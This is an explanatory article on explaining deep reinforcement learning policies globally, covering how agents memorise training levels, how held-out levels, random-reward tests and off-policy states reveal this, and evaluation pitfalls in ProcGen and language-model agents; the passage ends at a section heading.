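# Explaining a deep reinforcement learning policy as a whole when it may have memorised its training

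## What it means to explain a whole policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, picks an action and gets back a number, called the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its choices to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and what it has learned is stored in many numerical weights that nobody can read like a rule.

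Explainable reinforcement learning aims to make such a network understandable to people. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and finds no consensus on how to classify them. Much of the work explains single decisions, whereas a global explanation describes what the trained agent does across all the situations it could face. Global explanations are hard to get right because an agent can score perfectly by memorising the situations it trained on. A simple rule that fits everything the agent has done so far may then fail as soon as something changes.

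### The agent and what it learns

The usual formal model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run of the agent.

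The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a point scored a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now. The value function V(s) gives the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy from there on. The Q-value Q(s, a) gives the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best possible policy has an easy job: in each state it takes the action with the highest one. Q-learning estimates those values by repeated correction,

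Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which includes the reward that the agent has just received.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network to make those estimates. The resulting agent, the deep Q-network or DQN, is the basis for much of the later explanatory work. It plays games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, through an emulator interface that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. Mnih and colleagues converted the raw 210 by 160 pixel colour screen to greyscale, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84, and stacked the last four frames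 into one input. They stacked the frames because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving.

The network is convolutional. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds wherever its pattern appears. The first layer has 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, and the second applies 32 filters of 4 by 4 to the first layer's responses. A layer of 256 units combines the results, and the output layer has one unit per action, which gives that action's Q-value. The number of actions ranges from 4 to 18 depending on the game. With 18 actions, the network has roughly 680,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. Every calculation in it is open to inspection, but printing out the weights would explain nothing. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) still uses the same input format of 84 by 84 greyscale frames in stacks of four.

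The stack of frames is an observation of the game's state. The state itself, meaning where each object is and what happens next, is in the console's memory, and the agent gets only a picture of it. Papers often call the stack "the state", which is a problem only when someone wants to count states or change one.

### Local and global explanations

In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2019) design a Q-network that is easier to inspect. They describe a local explanation as one that explains the network's prediction for a specific input, while global explanations "attempt to understand the mapping learned by a neural network regardless of the ...". Amitai and Amir make nearly the same distinction in *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, between an agent's overall strategy and its decision in one specific state.

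Whether someone needs an explanation of a single decision or of the whole policy depends on what they are trying to find out. *STACHE* (2025) describes a taxi agent that generally performs well and then suddenly turns into a wall. An investigator wants to know which details of that situation caused the turn, and what would have had to differ for the taxi to drive on. A summary of the agent's driving habits would be of little help. Someone deciding whether to put the taxi on the road does need an explanation of the whole policy, since most of the situations the taxi will meet have not happened yet. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, calls policy-level explanations critical because they allow people to evaluate an agent's overall competency.

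Explanations of single decisions don't necessarily add up to an explanation of the whole policy. Researchers who try to combine them usually start from saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image to which the network's output is most sensitive. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) notes that researchers often use these maps to make claims about an agent's behaviour over many frames, and that there was no established literature testing whether the maps support such claims. If a map highlights the ball on one frame, the output on that frame is sensitive to the ball's pixels, but the claim that the agent tracks the ball also covers many other frames, most of which nobody has looked at.

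The two kinds of explanation can be combined. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) pairs demonstrations of the agent in carefully selected states with reward decomposition, a local method that splits the agent's expected reward into its separate sources. Reward decomposition was chosen after saliency maps did poorly in the same role in an earlier study. The combined method still requires someone to select the states.

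### Why nobody can list the inputs

A table listing the agent's action for every possible input would be a global explanation beyond dispute. For a very small problem, the policy is such a table. For the Atari agent, one input holds 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 pixel values. Each can be any of 256 shades of grey, so the number of possible inputs is 256 to the power 28,224, or about 10^67,970.

By contrast, an agent's experience in a training run is limited. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes 200 million frames, about 38 days of play at normal speed, as "fairly standard". The first DQN had only 10 million. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still trains for 200 million frames per run in its main experiments. Agents usually choose an action only on every fourth frame and repeat it in between, so 200 million frames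 amount to 50 million decisions. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) counts the training budget of published baselines this way. The network has therefore acted on at most 50 million different inputs, fewer than 10^8.

The comparison is a little unfair, because nearly all of those 10^67,970 arrays are visual static that no game would display. The hardware gives a tighter bound. The console has 128 bytes of working memory, or 1,024 bits, and Machado and colleagues point out that the memory's contents and the joystick input are together enough to infer the next state. A given game therefore has at most 2^1,024 memory states, or about 10^308. That is more than 67,000 orders of magnitude fewer, but still too many to enumerate. Searching outward from a single position does not help much either. Bellemare and colleagues calculate that looking one second ahead, with 18 actions on each of 60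 frames, takes about 10^75 simulation steps.

So "regardless of the input" cannot mean "for every input", which would not be a sensible aim even with unlimited computing time. A network given random pixels still produces Q-values, and hence an action, but an explanation that had to predict those actions would mostly describe noise. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) excludes such inputs by counting an input as a state only if the environment's rules define what happens next.

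Explaining a whole policy can mean explaining it over a stated set of states, which is then part of the explanation. The claim "the agent heads for the nearest pellet" can be checked only with a frequency and a set of states, such as "in 95 per cent of the states that its own play visits". That percentage is the explanation's fidelity, which is the share of states, drawn from a stated distribution, on which it correctly predicts the policy's action.

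Witty and colleagues sort states by how an agent could come to be in them, and their division is the most useful one for saying which set an explanation covers:

- On-policy states are those that the agent visits when it plays its own policy from the starting positions used in training.
- Off-policy states can also follow from those starting positions, but only if something other than the agent's policy chooses some of the actions.
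- Unreachable states are valid situations, with rules for what happens next, to which no behaviour at all leads from the training starts.

An off-policy state, meaning one that the finished policy would never visit by itself, may still have been in the training data, because agents explore while they learn. The first DQN began by acting entirely at random and still took one action in ten at random after its first million frames, so its training data included such states. Someone who has only the finished agent cannot tell which off-policy states it saw in training. Unreachable states avoid this problem because exploration could never have reached them.

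### A corridor with seven cells

A toy example shows how much depends on the choice of states. An agent is in a corridor of seven cells, numbered from left to right, and can move left, move right or stay. It always starts in cell 4. A coin always lies in cell 7, and reaching it earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. The agent could follow any of three policies. The first always goes right. The second goes towards the coin, wherever the coin is. The third is a lookup table with the entry "right" for cells 4, 5 and 6 and "stay" for every other cell.

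The three policies are indistinguishable in training, where each takes the agent from cell 4 to the coin in cell 7 in three moves and collects the same reward. If the agent starts in cell 2 instead, "always go right" and "go towards the coin" both reach the coin in five moves, while the lookup table never moves the agent from cell 2. If the agent starts in cell 4 but the coin is in cell 1, "always go right" takes the agent to cell 7, where it keeps pushing against the end wall. "Go towards the coin" turns left and reaches the coin in three moves. The lookup table also takes the agent to cell 7, where it stops.

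| Policy | Start 4, coin 7 (training) | Start 2, coin 7 | Start 4, coin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | reaches coin | reaches coin | no coin |
| Go towards the coin | reaches coin | reaches coin | reaches coin |
| Lookup table | reaches coin | no coin | no coin |

Neither change by itself is enough to tell the policies apart by reward alone. Moving the agent leaves the first two policies tied, and moving the coin leaves the first and third tied. Cell 2 is an off-policy position, because the agent could have walked there by going left from its usual start. The state with the coin in cell 1 is unreachable, because the agent cannot move the coin.

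A state consists of the agent's cell and the coin's cell, and there are 42 states in which the agent has not yet reached the coin. The training path covers 3 of them, another 3 are off-policy, and the remaining 36 are unreachable. The agent has three possible actions in each of the 39 states off the path, so 3^39 policies, about four billion billion, match the training behaviour exactly. Nearly all of them have no description shorter than a table listing the action for each state.

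Suppose the true policy is the lookup table and we explain it globally as "it goes towards the coin". This explanation correctly predicts all 3 actions on the training path, but only 3 of 6 over the states with the coin in cell 7, and 6 of 42 (14 per cent) over all states. A report of perfect fidelity would be accurate only for the training path, and would badly mislead readers if it didn't say so.

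The true Q-values distinguish "always go right" from the lookup table, but a trained network's estimates may not. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent steps left from cell 4, then follows its policy. Under "always go right", it reaches the coin on the fifth move, so the Q-value of stepping left is 0.9⁴, about 0.66. Under the lookup table, it gets stuck in cell 3, so the Q-value is zero. A trained network only estimates these values. If the agent never tried going left during training, the estimate for that move was never corrected by a reward and could be almost anything.

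Betting on the more natural rule is a reasonable instinct, but it does not decide between the first two policies ("always go right" is the simpler, since it does not require seeing the coin), and pure memorisation can succeed outside toy corridors too. Atari games in the original emulator were deterministic, so the same actions from the start always gave the same result. Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm named the Brute that exploits this by following the best action sequence it has found so far. Under one evaluation protocol, it outperformed the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 games. In their own test on Space Invaders, it averaged 1,432 points to the DQN's 673. They then gave the emulator a one-in-four chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of the new one, and the Brute's average fell to 148 while the DQN's stayed about the same, at 687. The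 DQN was evidently not replaying a fixed sequence, but this rules out little more than the crudest kind of memorisation, since a policy can react to the screen and still depend on details of the particular screens it trained on.

An agent's behaviour can mislead someone trying to explain it even if the agent was not built to memorise. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, Lee (2022) ran ordinary Q-learning, with a table instead of a neural network, on a 25 by 16 grid with a wall across part of the middle. The agent learned the best path from its start to the goal, so its score showed no problem. Lee then looked at two off-policy states. Under the best possible policy, one leads to the goal and the other does not, which would reveal the effect of the wall. Under the learned policy, neither leads to the goal, so anyone who judged the wall's effect from the agent's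 behaviour in those two states would conclude that it made no difference.

Training behaviour alone is not enough to determine which global explanation is true. To produce or judge one, it is best to first measure how much of the agent's success carries over to levels (starting configurations of the environment) that it did not train on. The next steps are to test the agent in states its own play never reaches, and to understand why training for reward leaves memorised solutions in place. After that, it makes sense to read the network's features, fit a readable summary and look for an algorithm inside the network, before deciding how far to trust the resulting account.

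## Measuring memorisation with held-out levels

To find out how much of an agent's success carries over, researchers let it play levels that it has never played and compare the scores. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, they have long kept back part of their data for such a test. Reinforcement learning was slower to adopt the habit. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed that papers commonly gave scores from the same environments in which the agents had trained. (Overfitting is the general term for a fit to the training data that does not carry over to new data.)

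The comparison needs new levels that resemble the old ones, which a level generator can supply. The generator starts from a number, the random seed, and builds the same level whenever it gets the same seed. Two lists of seeds with no number in common therefore give two separate sets of levels. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, define the generalisation gap on two such lists:

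gap = (1/N) Σ R(training level i) − (1/M) Σ R(held-out level j)

Here R is the total reward the policy collects in one run on a level, N is the number of training levels, and M is the number of held-out levels. M stayed at 100 while N varied.

### The procedure

1. Draw two pools of seeds from the same generator, with no seed in both.
2. Train on the first pool only. Whenever a run ends, the next one starts on a level from that pool.
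3. Test on the second pool while training goes on, without letting the test affect the network. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained their agents with a method called A3C, in which several workers play separate copies of the game and send gradients (the corrections to the weights) to a shared server. They added a test worker that keeps fetching the latest weights and playing held-out levels but never sends a gradient back.
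4. Report both scores over the whole of training.

The curves matter because the gap can appear late in training. A few of their agents with small training sets got worse on held-out levels as training continued. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau saw the same decline in a simulated throwing task with a single training seed. The agent first found a simple policy that helped a little on the test seeds, then lost that advantage as it fitted its training seed more closely.

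Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, ask that published results report the number of training seeds and an average over 1,000 runs on unseen seeds. They also forbid reloading a saved game or tampering with the random number generator during the test, either of which would let an agent retry for a better random outcome.

Witty and colleagues would call the states in a held-out level unreachable, because no behaviour leads from one level into another. The test samples only the unreachable states that the agent visits as it plays new levels from the same generator.

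### Perfect training scores, very different policies

Zhang and colleagues built their own maze game to control exactly what varied. Each maze holds five objects. Two add 1 point each, two subtract 1 point each, and the fifth, a key, adds 0.1 and ends the run. The agent loses 1 point if it fails to take the key within 200 steps, and 0.01 each time it bumps into a wall. The best possible total is therefore 2.1 in every maze, while an untrained agent usually runs out of time and ends below zero.

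The game has three versions. Basic is an empty room of 9 by 9 cells, Blocks is a 13 by 13 room with eight single-cell obstacles in random places, and Tunnel is a 13 by 13 room whose internal walls form corridors. Agents were trained on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels of each version.

Training reward reached the optimum in all twelve combinations, but test reward did not. It rose with the number of training levels and fell with the difficulty of the maze, and agents with only ten training levels did badly everywhere. In the Basic mazes, the convolutional agents' average test rewards were −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 for the four sizes of training set. These are averages over the three of twenty training runs with the highest training scores, because some reinforcement learning runs fail. Selecting by training score avoided favouring agents that happened to do well on the test.

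The agent trained on ten levels and the agent trained on 10,000 both score 2.1 on their training levels, so training scores alone don't distinguish them. "It collects the two good objects, avoids the two bad ones and then takes the key" is a fair global explanation of both agents on those levels. On new levels, it still fits the agent trained on 10,000 levels but not the one trained on ten.

### Rewards that only memory can fit

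It is tempting to think that these networks are too small to memorise much. Zhang and colleagues raise the point themselves: compared with supervised learning, the networks in reinforcement learning tend to be smaller, and an agent sees an enormous number of different states. They tested it by making part of the reward impossible to learn in any other way:

1. In each training level, flip the sign of each object's reward with probability p, independently of the other objects. An object worth 1 point may now cost 1 point.
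2. Derive the flips from the level's seed, so that they are the same every time the agent returns to that level.
3. Rescale the rewards so that the best total is again 2.1, and discard any level in which every object has become negative.
4. Train as before, and test on held-out levels with the ordinary rewards.

At p = 0.5, an object's type does not predict its value. The agent can score well in training only by recognising each level and remembering which objects are good there. These memories do not help on the new levels used for testing, so it cannot play well on them.

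The table gives training reward and then test reward for the convolutional agents in the Basic mazes.

| Training levels | p = 0 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.8 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / 0.3 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.2 / 0.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

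In the last column, the agents fit 1,000 levels of pure coin flips almost perfectly, or about 5,000 flips at five objects per level. They reach their capacity somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 levels, where the training reward drops to 1.2, still far above an untrained agent's. The shortfall is larger in the Tunnel mazes.

The cell for 10,000 levels and p = 0.2 is more surprising. The agents score 1.6 in training and 1.5 on the test, so the gap has nearly closed, whereas with 1,000 levels and the same noise they score 2.0 and 1.1. A likely reading is that 10,000 levels hold too many exceptions to store, which leaves the agents with the general rule. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau found something similar with a version of the test for control tasks, which have no objects to flip. They cut the range of one variable, such as the angle of a pole that the agent has to balance, into three bins, and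 multiplied the reward in some bins by a random number between −1 and 1, fixed for each seed. With one training seed the agent learned the random rewards. With 100 seeds it learned the true reward underneath, until they randomised every bin and its performance collapsed. (The pole task is a lenient one for this purpose, as they note, because any positive reward encourages the agent to keep the pole up.)

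The random-reward test measures what a kind of network can memorise under a given training method. It can't be run on a finished policy, and it doesn't show that an agent trained on ordinary rewards did memorise. The same convolutional networks score 2.1 on new levels after training on 10,000 regular ones. But the test does rebut the argument that a network this small must have learned a rule because it lacked the capacity to memorise.

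### Why added noise misses memorising networks

Many researchers used to guard against memorisation more cheaply, by adding randomness to the environments in which the agent had trained. One way is to use sticky actions, the random repeats with which Machado and colleagues tripped up the Brute. If the agent proposes action aₜ at time t, the environment executes

Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ζ, or aₜ₋₁ with probability ζ,

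where ζ is the stickiness, usually 0.25. With random starts, the agent begins somewhere else in a familiar level. Both expose a fixed action sequence like the Brute's.

Zhang and colleagues trained agents without sticky actions or random starts, then tested them on their training levels with one or both added. In the Basic mazes, agents that failed on held-out levels still scored highly on their training levels in all three conditions.

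The Brute stores its actions by time step, such as left at step 17 and fire at step 18, so one repeated action puts the rest of the sequence out of step with the game. A network that has memorised its levels stores actions by what is on the screen. If a sticky action pushes the agent one cell off its path, the screen looks almost the same as before. The agent has probably been in that cell during training, because it samples its actions and sometimes strays by itself, so it steps back onto the path. Zhang and colleagues call this a "soft" lookup table and show it in an agent trained on ten levels. When the agent tries to go right and the environment moves it up instead, it comes back down, tries again, and ends with nearly the full reward. Sticky actions do take the agent into off-policy states, but only those right beside its usual path.

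Adding more noise did not help. At a stickiness of 0.99, the environment nearly always executes the action proposed one step earlier, yet training scores fell only a little, because an action that suited the last position usually suits the next. A harsher variant repeats the action last executed, so one action can persist for a long time. At high stickiness, every agent failed under this variant, including those that did well on new levels. Under either definition, the curves for agents trained on 10 levels and on 10,000 were nearly identical.

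Random starts are a bigger change, and the evidence on them is mixed. In one Tunnel maze from its training set, the ten-level agent started in an unfamiliar place and spent all 200 steps stuck in the bottom right corner, for a total of −1.34. An agent with 10,000 training levels easily handled the same start, though it skipped one of the good objects. A third agent, trained on 1,000 levels with coin-flip rewards, also played well from new starts, even though it could only have memorised which objects to choose. The researchers picked these single runs as representative, so the average scores are stronger evidence.

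Still, the third agent is a useful case for anyone writing a global explanation. It had learned to navigate mazes in general but had memorised what to collect in each level. The explanation "It navigates to the valuable objects" would correctly describe how it moves on new levels, but not which objects it chooses. Random starts test whether the agent can navigate, but only new levels test whether it seeks out valuable objects.

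### Dense and convolutional networks

The network's design also affects how much of what it learns carries over to held-out levels. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so what it learns about a diamond in one corner applies in the others. In a dense network, or multi-layer perceptron, each unit has a separate weight for every input, so the network has to learn about the diamond separately for each position. The convolutional network's built-in preference for treating an object the same way everywhere is an example of an inductive bias. It suits ordinary mazes, where an object is worth the same wherever it lies.

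Zhang and colleagues compared dense and convolutional networks on the Basic mazes. With regular rewards, both reached 2.1 in training, but the dense networks' test rewards of −0.6, 0.9, 1.6 and 1.9 were lower than the convolutional networks' at every training set size. With coin-flip rewards on 10,000 levels, the dense networks fitted the training set better, at 1.3 against 1.2. This is a small difference between averages of three agents, and it reversed when the researchers made the convolutional networks bigger. The bigger networks reached 1.6 on the same coin-flip rewards, and they still did better than the dense networks on new mazes with regular rewards, scoring 1.4 against 0.9 after training on 100 levels.

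The networks that could memorise the most were therefore also among those that generalised best. Neither a network's size nor its score on the random-reward test shows whether it has memorised or generalised.

### How many levels are enough

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how performance varied with the number of training levels in CoinRun, a platform game they designed for the purpose. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles that kill on contact to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. They trained agents on eight fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply, which came to about 2 million different levels in one training run. They repeated everything five times with fresh training sets. They used two networks, one with the three convolutional layers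 of the later DQN and a deeper one known as IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved for some of the set sizes.

| Training levels | Three layers: training / test | Gap | Deeper: training / test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 / 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 0.3 |
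| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 / 98.3 | −0.2 |

At 16,000 levels, the three-layer network still has a gap about twice the spread between repeated runs, while the deeper network's gap is too small to distinguish from noise. At 100 levels the two networks are indistinguishable, so the deeper network did not help until it had enough variety to learn from.

The procedure requires both the training and test scores because the gap between them can mislead on its own. A policy that did nothing, for example, would have a gap of zero. For the three-layer network, as the number of training levels increases from 100 to 16,000, the gap narrows because the test score rises by 21 points and the training score falls by 10. With unlimited levels, the gap is under one point, but the agent still fails about one level in ten.

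The smallest gap an evaluation can detect depends on the number of test levels. If an agent solves 88 per cent of levels, an estimate from 100 held-out levels has a standard error of about 3 points, which is too large to detect a gap of 1.7 points. Cobbe and colleagues averaged over 10,000 runs, which reduces the error to about 0.3 points.

They then repeated the experiment on two other games, using the deeper network with a memory component. CoinRun-Platforms scatters several coins over larger levels with moving monsters. After training on 100 levels, agents scored 14.0 on the training levels and 2.2 on the test levels. With 6,400 training levels, the scores were 11.7 and 11.4. Agents needed far more levels for RandomMazes, even though it has the plainest graphics of the games. Its mazes measure between 3 and 25 cells on a side, and the agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch around it. With 16,000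 training levels, agents solved 99.2 per cent of training mazes and 87.5 per cent of new ones. The gap closed somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 levels.

Other environments need far fewer training levels. NetHack is a dungeon game that generates more than 50 new floors for each game. Küttler and colleagues trained agents on limited sets of seeds, either to reach a high score or to find the staircase down, and tested them on 100 held-out seeds. With about 1,000 or more training seeds, the gap between training and test performance was narrow. They conclude that this much variety makes memorisation infeasible, which is stronger than the evidence allows. The maze agents above memorised 1,000 levels of random rewards, so the narrow gap more likely means that memorising was no longer the easier way to get reward. The result also covers only the early part of the game, since in their main experiments,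 which used a new seed for every run, the best type of character reached the fifth or sixth floor on average.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau needed the fewest training seeds to close the gap between training and held-out performance. About 10 were enough in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, and 5 in Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball into a box. But when they put five boxes in the scene and told the agent which one was the target, the gap remained at 100 seeds. They also built a task from photographs and scanned digits, in which the agent starts at the centre of a covered image, uncovers a patch with each move and guesses what the image shows. A gap remained in that task after training on 10,000 images.

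These numbers range from 5 to more than 64,000, for fairly clear reasons. One is how much the generator varies between seeds. In Thrower a seed sets only the position of one box, so a handful of seeds covers the possibilities well, whereas in RandomMazes it sets the layout of an entire maze, and a thousand layouts are a tiny sample. The network and the training method also matter. In CoinRun, the deeper network had about the same gap with 4,000 levels as the three-layer one had with 16,000. With 500 CoinRun levels, Cobbe and colleagues improved test scores by penalising large weights and by covering random patches of the image with coloured blocks, and improved them more by occasionally replacing the agent's action with a random one. Noise can evidently reduce memorisation in some games, even though it is poor at detecting it.

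The number of training levels needed in one game is therefore not much use in another. It is safer to plot test score against the number of training levels for the environment being studied, adding levels until the score stops rising, and to compare the result with a run on unlimited levels if the generator allows one.

Even when the gap is zero, the scores can't distinguish between some explanations. Every CoinRun level has its coin at the far right, in both the training set and the test set, so an agent that heads for the coin would get the same scores as one that always goes right, as in the seven-cell corridor. Held-out levels can reveal an agent's reliance only on details that differ between levels.

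### Train and test gaps in 2026

Much of the current work on generalisation uses ProcGen, a set of games with generated levels that includes a version of CoinRun. Researchers usually train on the first 200 levels of a game and test on levels outside that range. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) does this, with an endless stream of test levels from number 200 onwards. Judging by the CoinRun curve, training on 200 levels almost certainly leaves a large gap between training and test performance. This gap is useful for comparing training methods, but it makes a typical ProcGen agent a poor candidate for an explanation in general terms unless someone has measured how it does on new levels.

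In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) argues that even this measurement lacks a reference point, and adds the score of an agent that acts at random on the same levels, under the same evaluation code. He trained agents on 200 levels of eight games and tested them on 100 held-out levels.

He also compared two ways of choosing an action at test time. The networks give a probability for each of 15 actions. The agent can sample an action from those probabilities, as it does in training, or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy selection. The table shows held-out scores for four of the games, each averaged over six trained networks.

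| Game | Random play | Drawn from the policy | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the same weights score five times as much as random play under one rule and about half as much under the other. In FruitBot, the greedy rule scores higher. When a policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, as in StarPilot, the two rules give about the same score.

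Two things might explain why always choosing the most probable action can do worse than choosing at random. The first is vote-splitting. Several of the 15 actions do the same thing in a given game (Miner has three that all move left), so a move whose probability is divided among them can lose to a less probable move. Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing, but Miner and Heist still stayed below random play. The second is that a greedy agent may repeat a failing move indefinitely, where a random one would eventually get unstuck by chance. He considers this plausible but did not isolate its effect.

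Heist is the clearest case of memorisation in the study. On held-out levels, the agent is indistinguishable from random play. With longer training, its score on the 200 training levels rose to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play on the same levels, but its held-out score did not change.

Most of these agents were trained for only 8 million steps, which probably leaves their action probabilities more spread out than usual, so the two rules may differ less in fully trained agents. But the problem could also affect published gaps. Keshari checked the released code of twelve ProcGen projects from 2019 to 2025 and found eleven that test on held-out levels. All eleven draw actions at random for agents of this type, and nine do so without an explicit choice where the evaluation happens. Six report a running average over recent test runs during training, which mixes results from several versions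 of the policy. He does not claim that any published number is wrong.

Anyone writing a global explanation has to state which action rule it describes. A summary such as "in this situation it goes left" usually describes the most probable action, and people measure fidelity against that action. For the Miner agents, such a summary could be perfectly faithful to a policy that plays worse than chance, even though the policy that training produced plays fairly well.

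### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Language models that act as agents also overfit, including to the wording of their instructions. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, call this prompt overfitting: a policy earns much more reward with the prompt format it trained on than with another format that carries the same information. They trained small models, mainly of 78 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on household tasks and on a grid world described in text. Two of the models solved over 90 per cent of the household tasks in the training format, but success fell by more than 30 per cent when the prompt was paraphrased. Training on four formats at once made results more even across formats but lowered the best ones. It worked better to add a training term that makes the network's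 internal representations of the same situation more alike across formats. With this term, the smallest model reached 92 per cent on a fifth, unseen format, against 77 per cent after ordinary training on all four. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, studied transfer between tasks by training models of 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text environments. After training on easy tasks in a simulated web shop, the larger model's score on hard test tasks there rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training in any one environment raised the score there by 15 to 65 points, but changed the average score in the other four by between −3.2 and +6.7. These figures compare a model before and after training, so they show narrow transfer but do not give a generalisation gap in the sense used for mazes. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) recommends lightly randomising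 the states during training, and found that the resemblance between two environments' texts was not the main factor in transfer. Language-model policies do seem to overfit to surface details in a similar way, but testing whether they memorise individual training tasks, as the maze agents memorised levels, would require comparing training tasks with held-out tasks from the same source.

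## Testing the policy in states its own play never reaches

Held-out levels can't show whether a CoinRun agent seeks the coin or just goes right, because the coin is at the right-hand end of every level. Many Atari games have no level generator and start in the same position every time, so an agent that learns one of them has, in effect, a single training level. To see what its policy does in states it doesn't reach by itself, a researcher has to put the agent in them, either by letting another player control part of the run or by editing the game.

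### Repetition, interpolation and extrapolation

Witty and colleagues set a separate standard for each of their three kinds of state. Each standard requires the agent's estimate of its future reward to be close to the reward it actually gets, and that reward to be close to the best possible. Here v̂(s) is the agent's estimate in state s, v_π(s) is the average return that the policy π earns from s, and v*(s) is the return of the best policy. The matching Q-values are q̂, q_π and q*, and δ and β are small tolerances.

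- Repetition: |v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v*(s) − v_π(s) < β, for every on-policy state s.
- Interpolation: |q̂(s, a) − q_π(s, a)| < δ and q*(s, a) − q_π(s, a) < β, for every off-policy state s and every action a.
- Extrapolation: the same two conditions as for interpolation, for every unreachable state s and every action a.

A state counts as on-policy only if the agent's own play reaches it with a probability above a third small number, α. It counts as reachable only if at least one policy reaches it with a probability above α.

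Repetition is the weakest standard, and a score on the training game measures only repetition. An agent that keeps its Q-values in a table can meet the first two standards without generalising. In the seven-cell corridor, it could explore until its entries were correct for all six positions with the coin in cell 7 and still have learned nothing about a coin in cell 1. Only extrapolation distinguishes this agent from one that has learned a rule.

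Nobody can check every state in a real game, so Witty and colleagues sample states and measure two quantities in each. Value estimate error is v̂(s) − v_π(s), which is positive when the agent overestimates the state's value. Total accumulated reward is the expected undiscounted sum of rewards from s to the end of the run. Suppose the corridor's lookup-table agent is in cell 3 and its network estimates the cell's value at 0.7. The agent never moves again, so its total reward is 0 and its value estimate error is 0.7.

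Total reward alone can be misleading, because a low total may come from a bad policy or from a position in which no agent could score. The value estimate error does not have this problem, since an agent with accurate estimates would predict no reward from such a position. Witty and colleagues also trained a benchmark agent on each edited version of their game to see what score was attainable there.

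### Letting someone else play first

Off-policy states don't require any editing. Another player only has to choose some of the actions, and Witty and colleagues did this in three ways:

1. Random actions mid-run: the agent plays n steps, then takes 10 or 20 random actions, then carries on with its own policy.
2. Human starts: the agent takes over from a position that a person reached after n steps. Four people played 30 games each, and 75 of the longer action sequences supplied the positions.
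3. Agent swaps: a different trained agent plays the first n steps. Five agents with different networks or training took this part.

The value of n ranged from 100 to 900. Random actions resemble sticky actions but push the agent further from its path, and it may die before it regains control. A second agent may play so much like the first that the handover position isn't off-policy. People are useful partly because they try things for novelty or fun as well as for reward, which takes them to positions that a reward-seeking program would skip.

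All three methods change many details at once. If an agent fails after a human start, the cause could be where the player stands, where the enemies are or how much of the board is already complete. To find the cause, a researcher needs a game in which they can change one detail and leave the rest alone.

### Amidar with one detail changed

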